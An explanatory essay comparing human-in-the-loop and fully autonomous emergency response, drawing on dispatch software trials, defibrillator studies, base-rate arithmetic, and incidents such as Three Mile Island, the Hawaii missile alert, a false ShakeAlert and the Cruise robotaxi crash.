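# Human-in-the-loop versus fully autonomous emergency response

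## Emergency decisions and the places a human can hold in them

Emergency response means noticing a danger, working out what it is and getting help there in time. For most of history people did all of this, but machines now do parts of it and occasionally the whole. A public defibrillator analyses a heart rhythm and determines whether a shock would help, and a modern car can brake before its driver has seen the pedestrian. A human-in-the-loop system acts only after a person has decided on or approved the action. A fully autonomous system chooses the response and carries it out before any person can affect it. It is hard to say which does less harm, largely because people make mistakes that a machine would avoid but are also the most likely to notice that the machine is dealing with the wrong problem. Here, "operator" means anyone with a role in an emergency decision, such as a dispatcher,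 a pilot, a control-room worker or a bystander with a defibrillator.

### One ambulance call in four steps

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. In an emergency, these stages amount to detecting, classifying, deciding and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system usually can't be described simply as automated or not.

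*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) gives timings for the steps in an emergency response, taken during a trial of call-analysis software at Copenhagen's ambulance service. Suppose a man collapses at home. The service depends on his wife to detect the emergency and dial 112. The police answer first and transfer her to a medical dispatcher, which takes about 15 seconds. The dispatcher, a nurse or a paramedic with six weeks of extra training, must classify the emergency as a cardiac arrest, in which the heart has stopped pumping blood, or as something else, such as a faint or a seizure. In the confirmed arrests that the trial analysed, recognition took about 1.7 minutes from the start of the call. The dispatcher then decides what to send, which for a suspected arrest is an ambulance and a vehicle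 with a physician on board. The service acts on that decision by sending the vehicles, and the dispatcher talks the wife through chest compressions, typically starting about two and a half minutes into the call.

Engineers have found something to automate at each of these points. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* describes wearables, smart speakers and surveillance cameras that might detect an arrest without a caller, which could help people who collapse alone. It also covers drones that deliver defibrillators, which automate part of the action. The Copenhagen software worked on classification. Each second, it used the conversation so far to calculate the probability that the call concerned a cardiac arrest. Once that probability crossed a preset threshold, a warning could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. On average, the probability crossed the threshold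 about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest.

The dispatcher decided whether to follow the warning or ignore it. Automating that step too would have been technically easy, requiring only a rule that sends the ambulance and the physician whenever the warning fires. One practical reason for caution is that the software was down for about a quarter of the calls during the study, and a service with dispatchers could carry on without it.

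A designer can automate the steps separately, but errors in one step carry over to the next. A dispatcher who mistakes a cardiac arrest for a faint may then choose a response that is right for a faint but wrong for the patient. A perfectly reliable automatic decision rule would do no better with the same wrong classification.

### Gates and switches

People use "human in the loop" loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that it can refer both to someone who labels training data and to a manager who could, in theory, overrule hiring software. They propose sorting the cases by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person's contribution. If it would not, the person is in the loop, a role they compare to a gate. If the process produces decisions by default while a person monitors it and can stop or change them, that person is on the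 loop, a role they compare to a switch.

By this test, a compulsory sign-off is a gate even if the person signing pays little attention. The classification also depends on the decision, so one system can fall into several categories. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop), can override the route (on the loop), and cannot correct emergency braking because it is over too quickly.

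The braking case is a little awkward for their scheme. Someone who adjusted the brake's sensitivity beforehand has shaped what it does, and Baum and Laux count this as a further, "anticipatory" form of on-the-loop control. That seems right as a description of who controls the system over its lifetime. But that person can't intervene when a pedestrian is in front of the car, so the response in any single emergency is fully autonomous, regardless of who chose the settings. A supervisor who reads the logs a week later doesn't change that either.

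In practice designers give people a say in one of three ways:

- **Approval:** the system advises and a person decides.
- **Veto:** the system acts unless a person stops it.
- **Escalation:** the system handles routine cases and passes the others to a person.

Under approval, the system acts only if a person agrees, whereas under veto it acts unless a person stops it. These are adjacent levels, five and six, on the scale of automation that Parasuraman and his co-authors used, but Baum and Laux object that this placement hides a difference in kind. If the operator is distracted for a minute during an emergency, a system that needs approval sends no help, while one subject to veto sends help along with any mistaken response the operator would have stopped. Under escalation, a person must approve the cases the system refers to them but may have no influence on the rest. Because the system decides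 which cases to refer, a hard case that the software classifies as routine never reaches a person.

A person can also hold one of these positions without doing anything useful in it. Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without real judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing. They also worry that people can lose their independence from the system they oversee. A clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system in intensive care may come to see danger in the patterns the system flags, and will then be a weaker check on it, even when she overrides it.

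### What 911 centres hand to software

American emergency call centres are mostly at an early stage of adopting AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on responses from 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres still considering AI as well as those running it on live calls, so actual use is presumably lower. Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

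Transcription and translation help the dispatcher classify a call, but she still decides how to classify it. Handing non-emergency calls to software goes further, because the software may deal with the caller without a human. According to Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026), some centres already do this, at a time when many are short of staff. This is probably safe for the most part, but someone or something must first establish that the call is not an emergency. A mistake at that step leaves a person in danger talking to a system designed for calls such as noise complaints.

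The US cybersecurity agency CISA's infographic *How Is AI Being Integrated Into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025) presents AI as a decision-support tool for staff, which leaves a person in the loop. The public does not always know about such tools. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without disclosing it publicly, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

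Staff may be more willing to automate classification than their centres' current tools suggest. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* describes an earlier survey that asked staff which capabilities would most relieve their workload. Automated triage, the sorting of calls by urgency, came second with 49%, behind translation (55%) and ahead of transcription (41%). Yet only 10% of the centres that had adopted AI were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. In the same survey, 42% of centres did not use AI yet but were interested in it. APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* announces a working group that will write a best-practice standard for call centres, covering training and legal questions among other topics.

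### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A missed emergency, or false negative, is a real emergency that gets no response or too weak a one. A false alarm, or false positive, is an emergency response to something that was not an emergency. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* reports both kinds of error among English call handlers. Among 39,136 dispatches there were 184 cardiac arrests. The handlers recognised 134 of them, missed 50, and mistook another 74 cases for cardiac arrests.

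Three measures summarise such a record. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the person or system catches, here 134 out of 184, or 72.8%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that the person or system does not flag, here 99.4%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 134 out of 208, or about 64%.

Positive predictive value is the measure that most often surprises people, because it depends on how rare the emergency is as well as on how good the detector is. If a centre received 10,000 calls, 100 of them for cardiac arrest, software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 90 of the arrests and 495 other calls, so only about 15% of its alerts would be correct.

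| | Arrest | No arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alert | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software catches nine arrests in ten and is wrong about only one ordinary call in twenty. Still, just 90 of its 585 alerts are real, about 15%. There are so many ordinary calls that a small error rate among them swamps the true alerts. In general, if a fraction *p* of calls are emergencies,

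positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If arrests made up a tenth of the calls instead of a hundredth, the same software would be right in two alerts out of three.

The real figures from Copenhagen are similar to the imaginary ones. The software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 (0.7%) were confirmed cardiac arrests that began before an ambulance crew arrived.

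| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 85.0% | 97.4% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.6% | 55.8% |

The software detected more of the arrests, but more than four in five of its alerts were false. A difference of only about two percentage points in specificity accounts for nearly all of the gap in the table's last column. A dispatcher who dismissed every alert without checking it would be right most of the time, but would miss every patient whose arrest only the software had detected.

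Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have caught 54 more arrests but sent 1,519 more ambulances under lights and sirens, a rise of 2.7%. The number of false alerts was much larger than 1,519, but most of those calls had received the full response anyway. The increase comes to about 28 additional ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. A city with spare ambulances might well accept this, but elsewhere it might leave another patient waiting. Raising the software's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more arrests.

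### The argument in three premises

The case against simply removing the person, and equally against simply keeping one, rests on three premises:

1. Operators make errors that automation would avoid.
2. Operators catch cases that automation cannot handle.
3. Both come from the same freedom to judge, so limiting one limits the other.

If all three are true, removing the human operator prevents both the errors and the rescues, and no rule about when operators may use their judgement will prevent the errors without also preventing some rescues.

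The typical error in the first premise is a wrong override, in which a person replaces a correct machine decision with an incorrect one, as when a dispatcher dismisses a true cardiac arrest alert. The typical rescue occurs in an out-of-design case, a situation that the system's builders did not provide for or that its inputs cannot represent. If the wife in Copenhagen had added that the dog was lying down as well and that her own head hurt, a dispatcher might well have thought of carbon monoxide and told her to get out of the house. The software estimated only the probability of cardiac arrest, so its output could not indicate that she should leave.

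In both cases, the dispatcher is allowed to override the alert and act on what she thinks is happening. Requiring her to always obey it would prevent her correct overrides as well as her wrong ones.

The third premise is also the easiest to overstate. A service could restrict judgement only where the machine is reliable, which could prevent wrong overrides without blocking rescues. But somebody would have to know during the call which sort of case it was, and the system's own confidence is a poor guide in cases it was not designed for. The premise also applies only to limits on judgement, since better training might reduce an operator's errors and leave her just as free. Finally, a rule that blocks some rescues could still be a very good one if it prevents fifty wrong overrides for each rescue it blocks, depending on how often each kind of case occurs and how much harm each mistake does.

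Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the system's errors will be caught. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make operators unlikely to disagree with the system even when they are free to. Their review then delays the response and catches few errors.

The evidence for the first two premises is lopsided. Services can count missed cardiac arrests by matching recorded calls against a registry, as Copenhagen did. An operator's rescue often leaves no such record, because the call ended well and nobody had a reason to review it.

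## Human errors that automation can remove

The claim that operators make errors automation would avoid is the easiest of the three premises to test, because defibrillators and emergency call centres record what people did. Defibrillators are especially useful because manufacturers sell some that give the shock automatically and others that require somebody to press a button, and the two versions differ in little else.

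### Five kinds of error

An operator can make a mistake at any step of an emergency response. She may not notice the emergency, or she may misclassify it, as when a dispatcher mistakes a cardiac arrest for a seizure. She may know what is happening but hesitate or take the wrong action. She may also leave an error uncorrected because she does not realise she has made it or has no quick way to undo it.

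People on long, quiet watches mostly err by failing to notice things. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. After half an hour, they missed noticeably more of them. Fatigue has a similar effect because it causes lapses in attention and slows reactions.

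Stress tends to narrow operators' attention to whatever seems most urgent. This helps if they have understood the situation, but if they haven't, they may stop looking at evidence that would change their minds. Stress therefore contributes both to misclassification and to the failure to correct it. Time pressure forces operators to either decide on little evidence or decide late, and can make some hasty and others hesitant.

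Machines do not get tired or frightened, so automation should be good at preventing errors that come from the operator's own state. Many other errors come from bad information. If a caller mistakenly says that the patient is breathing, a dispatcher may reason well and still reach the wrong conclusion, and so may software that listens to the same call. Automation can remove these errors only if it has a better source of information than the dispatcher had.

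### The shock button

An automated external defibrillator (AED) picks up the heart's electrical activity directly through adhesive pads, so nobody has to describe the patient to it. It checks mainly for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping and a shock may restore a normal rhythm. The rescuer switches the device on, attaches the pads and keeps everyone clear while it analyses the rhythm. If it finds a shockable rhythm, a semi-automatic model charges and prompts the rescuer to press the shock button, while a fully automatic model gives a warning and delivers the shock itself.

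The semi-automatic model therefore needs a rescuer's approval to act. Despite its name, the fully automatic model is closer to a veto design, because a rescuer can still switch it off or pull away the pads.

*Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,114 recordings from devices used between 2012 and 2014. The devices advised a shock in 1,091 of the 3,310 rhythm analyses recorded and no shock in the other 2,219. The study separated device errors from operator errors.

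| Error | Device | Operator or circumstances | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock wrongly advised | 15 | 28 | 1 | 44 |
| Shock wrongly not advised | 20 | 6 | 0 | 26 |
| Advised shock not delivered | 0 | 59 | 0 | 59 |
| Total | 35 | 93 | 1 | 129 |

Errors occurred in only about 4% of defibrillator analyses, but people or the circumstances of use caused 72% of them. In 33 of the 59 cases where a recommended shock was not given, the operator failed to deliver it. In 17 someone had removed the device, in eight the operator pressed the "off" button, and one had another cause. People can also disrupt the analysis itself, for instance by continuing chest compressions while the device is reading the heart rhythm.

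Zijlstra and colleagues' conclusion that fully automatic devices may prevent the majority of these errors looks optimistic. A fully automatic device would presumably have delivered most of the 33 shocks that operators failed to give. But people could still have removed it or switched it off, and they would still have disturbed the analysis in the other 34 cases. The 33 shocks are a majority of the undelivered ones, but only about a third of the human errors and a quarter of all errors.

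Some of the 59 shocks that were advised but not delivered were unnecessary. The study included 1,073 analyses of a shockable rhythm, 67 of which ended without a shock from the device. In 26 of those, the device wrongly advised against a shock. In the other 41, it correctly advised a shock that was not delivered. The remaining 18 undelivered shocks must have followed incorrect advice. Some operators may have seen the patient move, or they may have been lucky; the totals don't show which. The totals do imply that when an operator withheld an advised shock, it was the wrong outcome about seven times in ten.

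A fully automatic device would have given at least some of those 18 unnecessary shocks. The harm would probably have been small, since only two of the shocks that followed wrong advice changed the patient's rhythm. Full automation therefore looks favourable for defibrillators, but it would look much less so for a machine whose mistaken actions did serious damage.

In an older study, devices and operators each missed a larger share of the shocks that patients needed. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers 3,448 rhythms recorded in Boston between 1995 and 1997. It reports 132 errors, of which two were unnecessary shocks and 130 were failures to shock a patient with a shockable rhythm. Devices caused 55 of these failures and operators caused 70, with five unclassified. Together, devices and operators shocked 81% of the rhythms that needed it. Without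 the operator errors, the figure would have been about 91%.

Comparing the two studies suggests that the devices improved faster than their operators. Devices missed roughly 8% of shockable rhythms in Boston and 2% in the later study, while operators' share of the missed shocks rose from just over half to about 70%. The comparison is rough because the studies defined some things differently, but the pattern is what one would expect if manufacturers kept refining the algorithm while the rescuers were still new and nervous each time.

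The algorithms still miss some shockable rhythms. In *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of children's cardiac arrests, the device recognised 71 of 73 samples of ordinary ventricular fibrillation but only five of 12 samples of less common shockable rhythms. Removing the shock button does not help those patients, because neither semi-automatic nor fully automatic devices give a shock unless they detect a shockable rhythm.

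### Three students who found the off switch

Recordings from real arrests show errors made with the shock button, but not what would go wrong without it. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, compared semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators using 236 first-year medical students in Aachen, most of whom had no medical training. They assigned half the students to each type, using training models that delivered no current. Each student faced a manikin in a zipped jacket and was told only that the patient was unconscious, was not breathing and had no circulation, and that the device might help. The students then attended a 15-minute general lecture on defibrillation, with no practice and no instructions specific to their model, and repeated the test with the same type of device a week after the first attempt.

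| | Semi-automatic | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to shock, first test | 77.5 s | 85.2 s |
| Mean time to shock, second test | 55.0 s | 59.6 s |
| Shock delivered safely, first test | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Shock delivered safely, second test | 95.8% | 97.5% |

The automatic device was slower both times. About three seconds of the gap came from its programming. It delivered the shock 21 seconds after starting its analysis, while the semi-automatic device was ready for the user to press the button after 18 seconds. Beckers and colleagues could not fully explain the rest, but they suspected the software version and the timing of the voice prompts.

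The eight-second delay would lower the probability of survival by less than 1%, based on the 3–6% reduction per minute of delay in defibrillation given by Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025) in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*. Failing to deliver a shock is far more serious, and three students using the automatic device did so in the second test. The voice prompts confused them, and they looked for a shock button and switched the device off. Everyone in the semi-automatic group delivered a shock in that test.

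Three failures among 118 students are too few to establish a rate, but they are a new kind of error. The designers removed a button that people could forget to press, and people who expect that button may press something else. All three students had used the same type of device a week earlier and had since attended the lecture, so a little experience and general training did not prevent the mistake. Clearer prompts or a less accessible off switch might solve the problem. Either way, designers have to study how people behave with the new device, because removing the old errors may not reduce the total by the same number.

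### Standing clear

The usual argument for keeping the button is that a rescuer who controls the timing can check that nobody is touching the patient, whereas an automatic device might shock a bystander who is holding the patient's arm. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* by having a bystander hold the patient's arm. They randomised 176 laypeople to one type of device or the other and could analyse 150 of the attempts.

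Rescuer and bystander were both clear of the manikin in 34% of attempts with the automatic device and 18% with the semi-automatic one, which requires the rescuer to press a button to deliver the shock. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic device gave more instructions, and that rescuers using the semi-automatic device paid less attention to the bystander. Controlling the shock may have distracted them from making sure everyone was clear, which was the purpose of the button.

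Both results are poor. Even with the automatic device, somebody was touching the manikin in two out of three attempts. The danger to rescuers is probably low in practice, and Smyth and colleagues report that researchers have found very few cases of harm. But because most people fail this safety check, it is a poor reason to keep a human step.

Most of what can go wrong with a defibrillator happens before or after the shock. In the simulation study *Can Mobile Videocall Assist Laypersons' Use of Automated External Defibrillators?*, about a quarter of the laypeople left the cover on a pad, about a quarter put the pads in the wrong place, and one in eight did not connect the cable. A dispatcher guided some of the rescuers by voice or video. They switched the device on about 15 seconds sooner than rescuers working alone, but they took much longer to attach the pads and, on average, gave the shock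 later.

An even larger human failure comes earlier, when bystanders don't apply a defibrillator at all. According to the American Heart Association's *Executive Summary*, lay rescuers applied one to only 12.6% of people who had a cardiac arrest in public. Removing the device's shock button would not have changed what bystanders did for the other 87.4%.

### What the guidelines recommend

Current resuscitation guidelines do not recommend that buyers prefer fully automatic devices. Smyth and colleagues come closest, writing that errors most often come from how operators interact with the device, and that simulation studies suggest fully automatic models are safer, reduce errors and shorten the time to the shock. However, they simply recommend using AEDs. The claim about speed also conflicts with the Aachen result, which suggests that the time to the shock depends on the particular device and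 its prompts.

Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* (2025) describe both semi-automatic and fully automatic defibrillators and express no preference. This is defensible because the evidence in favour of automatic devices comes largely from manikin studies, and a public body would probably save more lives by putting more defibrillators within reach than by replacing working semi-automatic ones.

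### Why dispatchers miss cardiac arrests

Dispatchers have to judge from a frightened caller's description whether a patient's heart has stopped. Smyth and colleagues cite a review of 47 studies in which the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognised ranged from 46% to 98%. The review found no difference in accuracy between the sets of questions that different services used. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* puts the proportion missed during the first call at up to 25%. *Outline and validation of a new dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation educational bundle* cites an estimate that better handling of these calls could save more than 400 additional lives a year in Sweden.

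Breathing causes the most trouble when dispatchers try to recognise cardiac arrest. In 30–60% of cardiac arrests the patient shows agonal breathing, an abnormal pattern that persists because part of the brain stem is working. Callers describe it as gasping, moaning, gurgling or snorting. When the dispatcher asks whether the patient is breathing, a caller who sees this may honestly answer yes. Cardiac arrest can be even harder to recognise in people who collapse during sport, because they may keep breathing almost normally for a while with their eyes open.

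Seizure-like movements can also delay dispatchers in recognizing a cardiac arrest. In an American study of 3,502 arrests, 149 patients made such movements, and dispatchers took a median of 130 seconds to identify the arrest in those cases, compared with 62 seconds in the others. Yet 44% of the patients with seizure-like movements survived to leave hospital, compared with 16% of the rest. Agonal breathing is also associated with better survival. A simple count of missed arrests may therefore understate the harm, because prompt help could save many of the patients whose arrests are easiest to miss.

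Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies and found problems with both callers' answers and dispatchers' questioning. In one study, callers gave contradictory information about whether the patient was conscious in 54% of the unrecognised cardiac arrests. Some dispatchers did not ask about breathing. Others asked about consciousness and breathing late, after first pursuing the caller's own account of the problem, such as a seizure or a known illness.

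Ordinary software could stop dispatchers from skipping a question by requiring an answer before they continue. Sometimes a service needs only a better script. One British service added a question about the regularity of breathing to its seizure protocol and recognised more cardiac arrests as a result. Kirby and colleagues also found that simulation training helped dispatchers, so some of these errors can be avoided without automating any part of the decision.

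Mistakes that begin with the caller's description are harder to remove. In a study of 851 cardiac arrests that Smyth and colleagues summarise, speech-recognition software was faster than the dispatchers, but over the whole call the two were about equally good at recognising arrests. Replacing the dispatchers with the software would have corrected 52 missed arrests but introduced 38 new misses. This supports the first premise, but only weakly supports taking people out. Using both might work better than using either alone, although in the Copenhagen trial, showing dispatchers the software's alerts did not significantly increase how many arrests they recognised.

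A machine could also listen to the patient directly. In a proof-of-concept study, researchers trained a smart speaker and a phone to detect agonal breathing, and the system identified 97% of samples with very few false positives. However, they compared recordings from emergency calls with sounds from a sleep laboratory, which is an easier test than a noisy home. Nobody has yet shown that such devices improve survival.

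Even after a cardiac arrest has been recognised, it can be difficult to get someone at the scene to start chest compressions. *All sorts of colours of emotions* (Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 British call-handlers, most of whom met barriers to resuscitation in most of their cardiac arrest calls. More callers went ahead when dispatchers said "We need to do CPR" instead of "Do you want to do CPR". The new wording makes the decision for a frightened caller and requires no automation.

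The 2025 European guidelines take a similar approach to uncertainty. They tell people to call for help for any unresponsive person before checking breathing, and to start compressions when in doubt. Smyth and colleagues accept the additional false alarms this will produce because compressions seldom cause significant harm to someone whose heart is beating, while delay can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

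### Three Mile Island

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overrode a correct automatic response to an emergency. Shortly after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, a fault cut off the feedwater that carried heat away from the reactor system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut down one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other.

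They did this because a gauge showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they had been trained never to let that tank fill completely. The level was rising even though the reactor was losing water. They also thought the relief valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The operators did not close off the leak until 6:22, well over two hours after it began, reportedly at the suggestion of a supervisor arriving for the next shift. By then the water had fallen below the top of the core, and most of the severe damage came afterwards because the operators did not promptly restore the emergency cooling.

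The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The operators' override was clearly a mistake, and a lock that kept the pumps running until conditions had stabilised would probably have saved the reactor. Pilots have made comparable mistakes by disobeying correct collision warnings.

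The Commission blamed the operators but also criticised their training, the procedures and the design of the control room. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back emergency cooling in a similar way, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors had urged it to send out clearer instructions, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time. Better instructions might have prevented the error while leaving the operators free to stop the pumps when necessary.

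### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which told people to seek immediate shelter and said that this was not a drill. The state's emergency management agency had been running an unannounced exercise during a shift change, and a supervisor had played a recorded message to the staff coming on duty. According to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 inquiry, the recording contained the word "exercise" several times but also the sentence "This is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had heard that sentence but not the word "exercise", and believed the attack was real. His colleagues understood that it was an exercise.

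The software prompted him to confirm the alert, which he did, and no second person had to agree. A confirmation prompt can catch a misclick, but it won't stop someone who believes a missile is coming. By the officer's account, the original error was a misclassification, and the wrong action followed logically from it.

The correction took 38 minutes, although officials knew within a few minutes that the alert was false. The agency had a prepared message for announcing a missile but none for withdrawing the announcement, so staff had to write one and consult federal officials about how to send it. During the delay, many people in Hawaii believed they were about to die.

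Automation could easily have shortened that delay, since a prepared cancellation needs no judgement beyond the decision to send it. The agency later introduced such a cancellation. To prevent another false alert, it began requiring two people to send a missile warning, rather than automating the decision or removing the operator.

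## Cases a person recognises and a system does not

The second premise, that operators catch cases automation cannot handle, rests mostly on individual incidents. Some are documented in enough detail to check what a person knew or did that the system could not have known or done.

### Four sources of failure

A system can fail on a case for at least four reasons:

- The decisive fact is not in its input. A defibrillator reads the heart's rhythm and has no information about whether the patient signed a refusal of resuscitation.
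- A sensor or data feed is wrong, so the system responds sensibly to something that is not happening.
- The situation lies outside the design, and none of the available responses fits it.
- The system follows its rule correctly and defeats the rule's purpose. A lift that returns to the ground floor whenever the fire alarm sounds is following a good rule, unless the fire is on the ground floor.

Many real failures combine several of these cases. A person helps most reliably when a fact is missing, because she may already know it. She needs a second source of information to catch bad data, and another sensor might serve just as well. She has no prepared answer for a situation nobody foresaw, and neither does the system. When a rule defeats its purpose, she has to understand the purpose and be allowed to break the rule, which excludes a call-taker who would lose her job for leaving the script.

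### Ordering a pizza from 911

Suppose a woman dials 911, asks for a large pepperoni pizza and gives her address. A man who has been hitting her is in the room, listening. Software that sorts calls by topic would probably class this one as a prank or a wrong number, which is what most 911 calls about pizza are.

When a woman calls 911 and orders a pizza, a good call-taker notices that the request does not fit the number dialled and becomes suspicious. The call-taker can test the suspicion by saying that this is 911 and asking whether there is an emergency, yes or no. Someone who has misdialled will apologise and hang up. If the woman says yes and goes on ordering, most innocent explanations no longer fit, and the call-taker can ask another yes-or-no question, such as whether the man with her has a weapon. The call-taker then sends the police, even though the woman has asked only for a pizza.

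The dispatcher guessed why someone would order a pizza from an emergency line, asked a simple question to test the guess, and had the authority to act on the answer. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest software could do none of this, because it only listened and could flag only one condition. But a conversational system could ask the same question. The pizza ruse has also circulated online for years, so it is almost certainly in the training data of current language models. A designer who has heard of the ruse can plan for it, and it is then no longer a case outside the system's design.

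Human call-takers also sometimes miss the ruse. In Oregon, Ohio, in 2019, a woman used it to get help for her mother, and the dispatcher first told her she had the wrong number. He understood only when she insisted that he was missing the point. He later said other dispatchers had told him they would not have caught it. The case is a good reason to prefer a listener that can consider a caller's purpose and ask questions. Only humans used to be able to do this, but some automated systems now can too.

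### An earthquake that did not happen

At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, people in the San Francisco Bay Area received phone alerts to drop, cover and hold on because of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alerts came from ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs to give people a few seconds' notice of strong shaking. "The Shake Alert system is fully automated," its chief scientist said in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). The system needs data from at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, before it issues an alert.

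Five stations supplied false readings that morning. USGS's preliminary account, *Updates ShakeAlert False Alert M5.9 Earthquake near Carson City, NV* (2026), attributes the readings from three stations to a communications fault between Reno and the data centres, those from the fourth to a broken seismometer, and those from the fifth to local noise in a city. The software's safeguards against such signals did not prevent the false alert.

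Requiring four stations is a strong safeguard only if they fail independently, because one shared fault can undo most of the protection. As an invented example, suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading in any given minute. Four particular stations would then all be wrong together about once in a trillion minutes, or two million years. If three of them depend on the same link, and the link fails as often as a station does, all four would be wrong whenever the link and the fourth station failed in the same minute. That would happen about once in a million minutes, or two years.

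Staff who watch the system around the clock checked the data after the alert went out, decided it was false and removed the event from the website. The public cancellation on X came at 8:45, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada Appears to Have Been Fake* (2025). That was 39 minutes after the alert, almost exactly as long as Hawaii took to withdraw its missile warning.

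Catching this error probably didn't need human judgement. A scientist who helps run the system told Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, that the software should have discarded the bad data. She also said that this was the first mistaken warning since alerts began in October 2019. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* cites more than 170 real alerts over the same period. A seismologist who checked every alert first would presumably have stopped the false one, but the check would have used up the few seconds of warning that make real alerts useful. People cause false alarms here too. Graff reports that in 2023 the MyShake app woke its users at 3:19 a.m. with a test meant for seven hours later, which a spokesman blamed on a time zone mix-up.

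### The robotaxi that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked too late and ran over her. It stopped, then set off again towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

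| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the woman in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that it is already moving |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

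After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the taxi still or pulled it out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. Pulling over is often sensible because a stationary car can cause another crash, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for taxis that blocked streets. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that in this case the software classified the impact as coming from the side and commanded the taxi to pull over. The taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software did not register this because of a location error, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

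Exponent found no hardware or software that failed to work as built. A side camera had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. The car stopped after 20 feet, when it could have gone up to 100, because a wheel was spinning against her legs and the software treated the odd readings as a fault.

This is better evidence for the second premise than the false earthquake is. Exponent conceded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". The driver would only need to know that somebody who was in front of the car a moment ago, and has vanished, may be under it. The first collision is less clear, because three-quarters of a second is too short for most people to react, but a driver who had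 seen the woman hit in the next lane might already have been slowing down.

But the human driver at the scene had just hit a pedestrian and driven away. Although an attentive person is a fair standard for designing the taxi, a prediction of what would happen with people at the wheel also has to account for drivers who are inattentive or drunk, or who flee.

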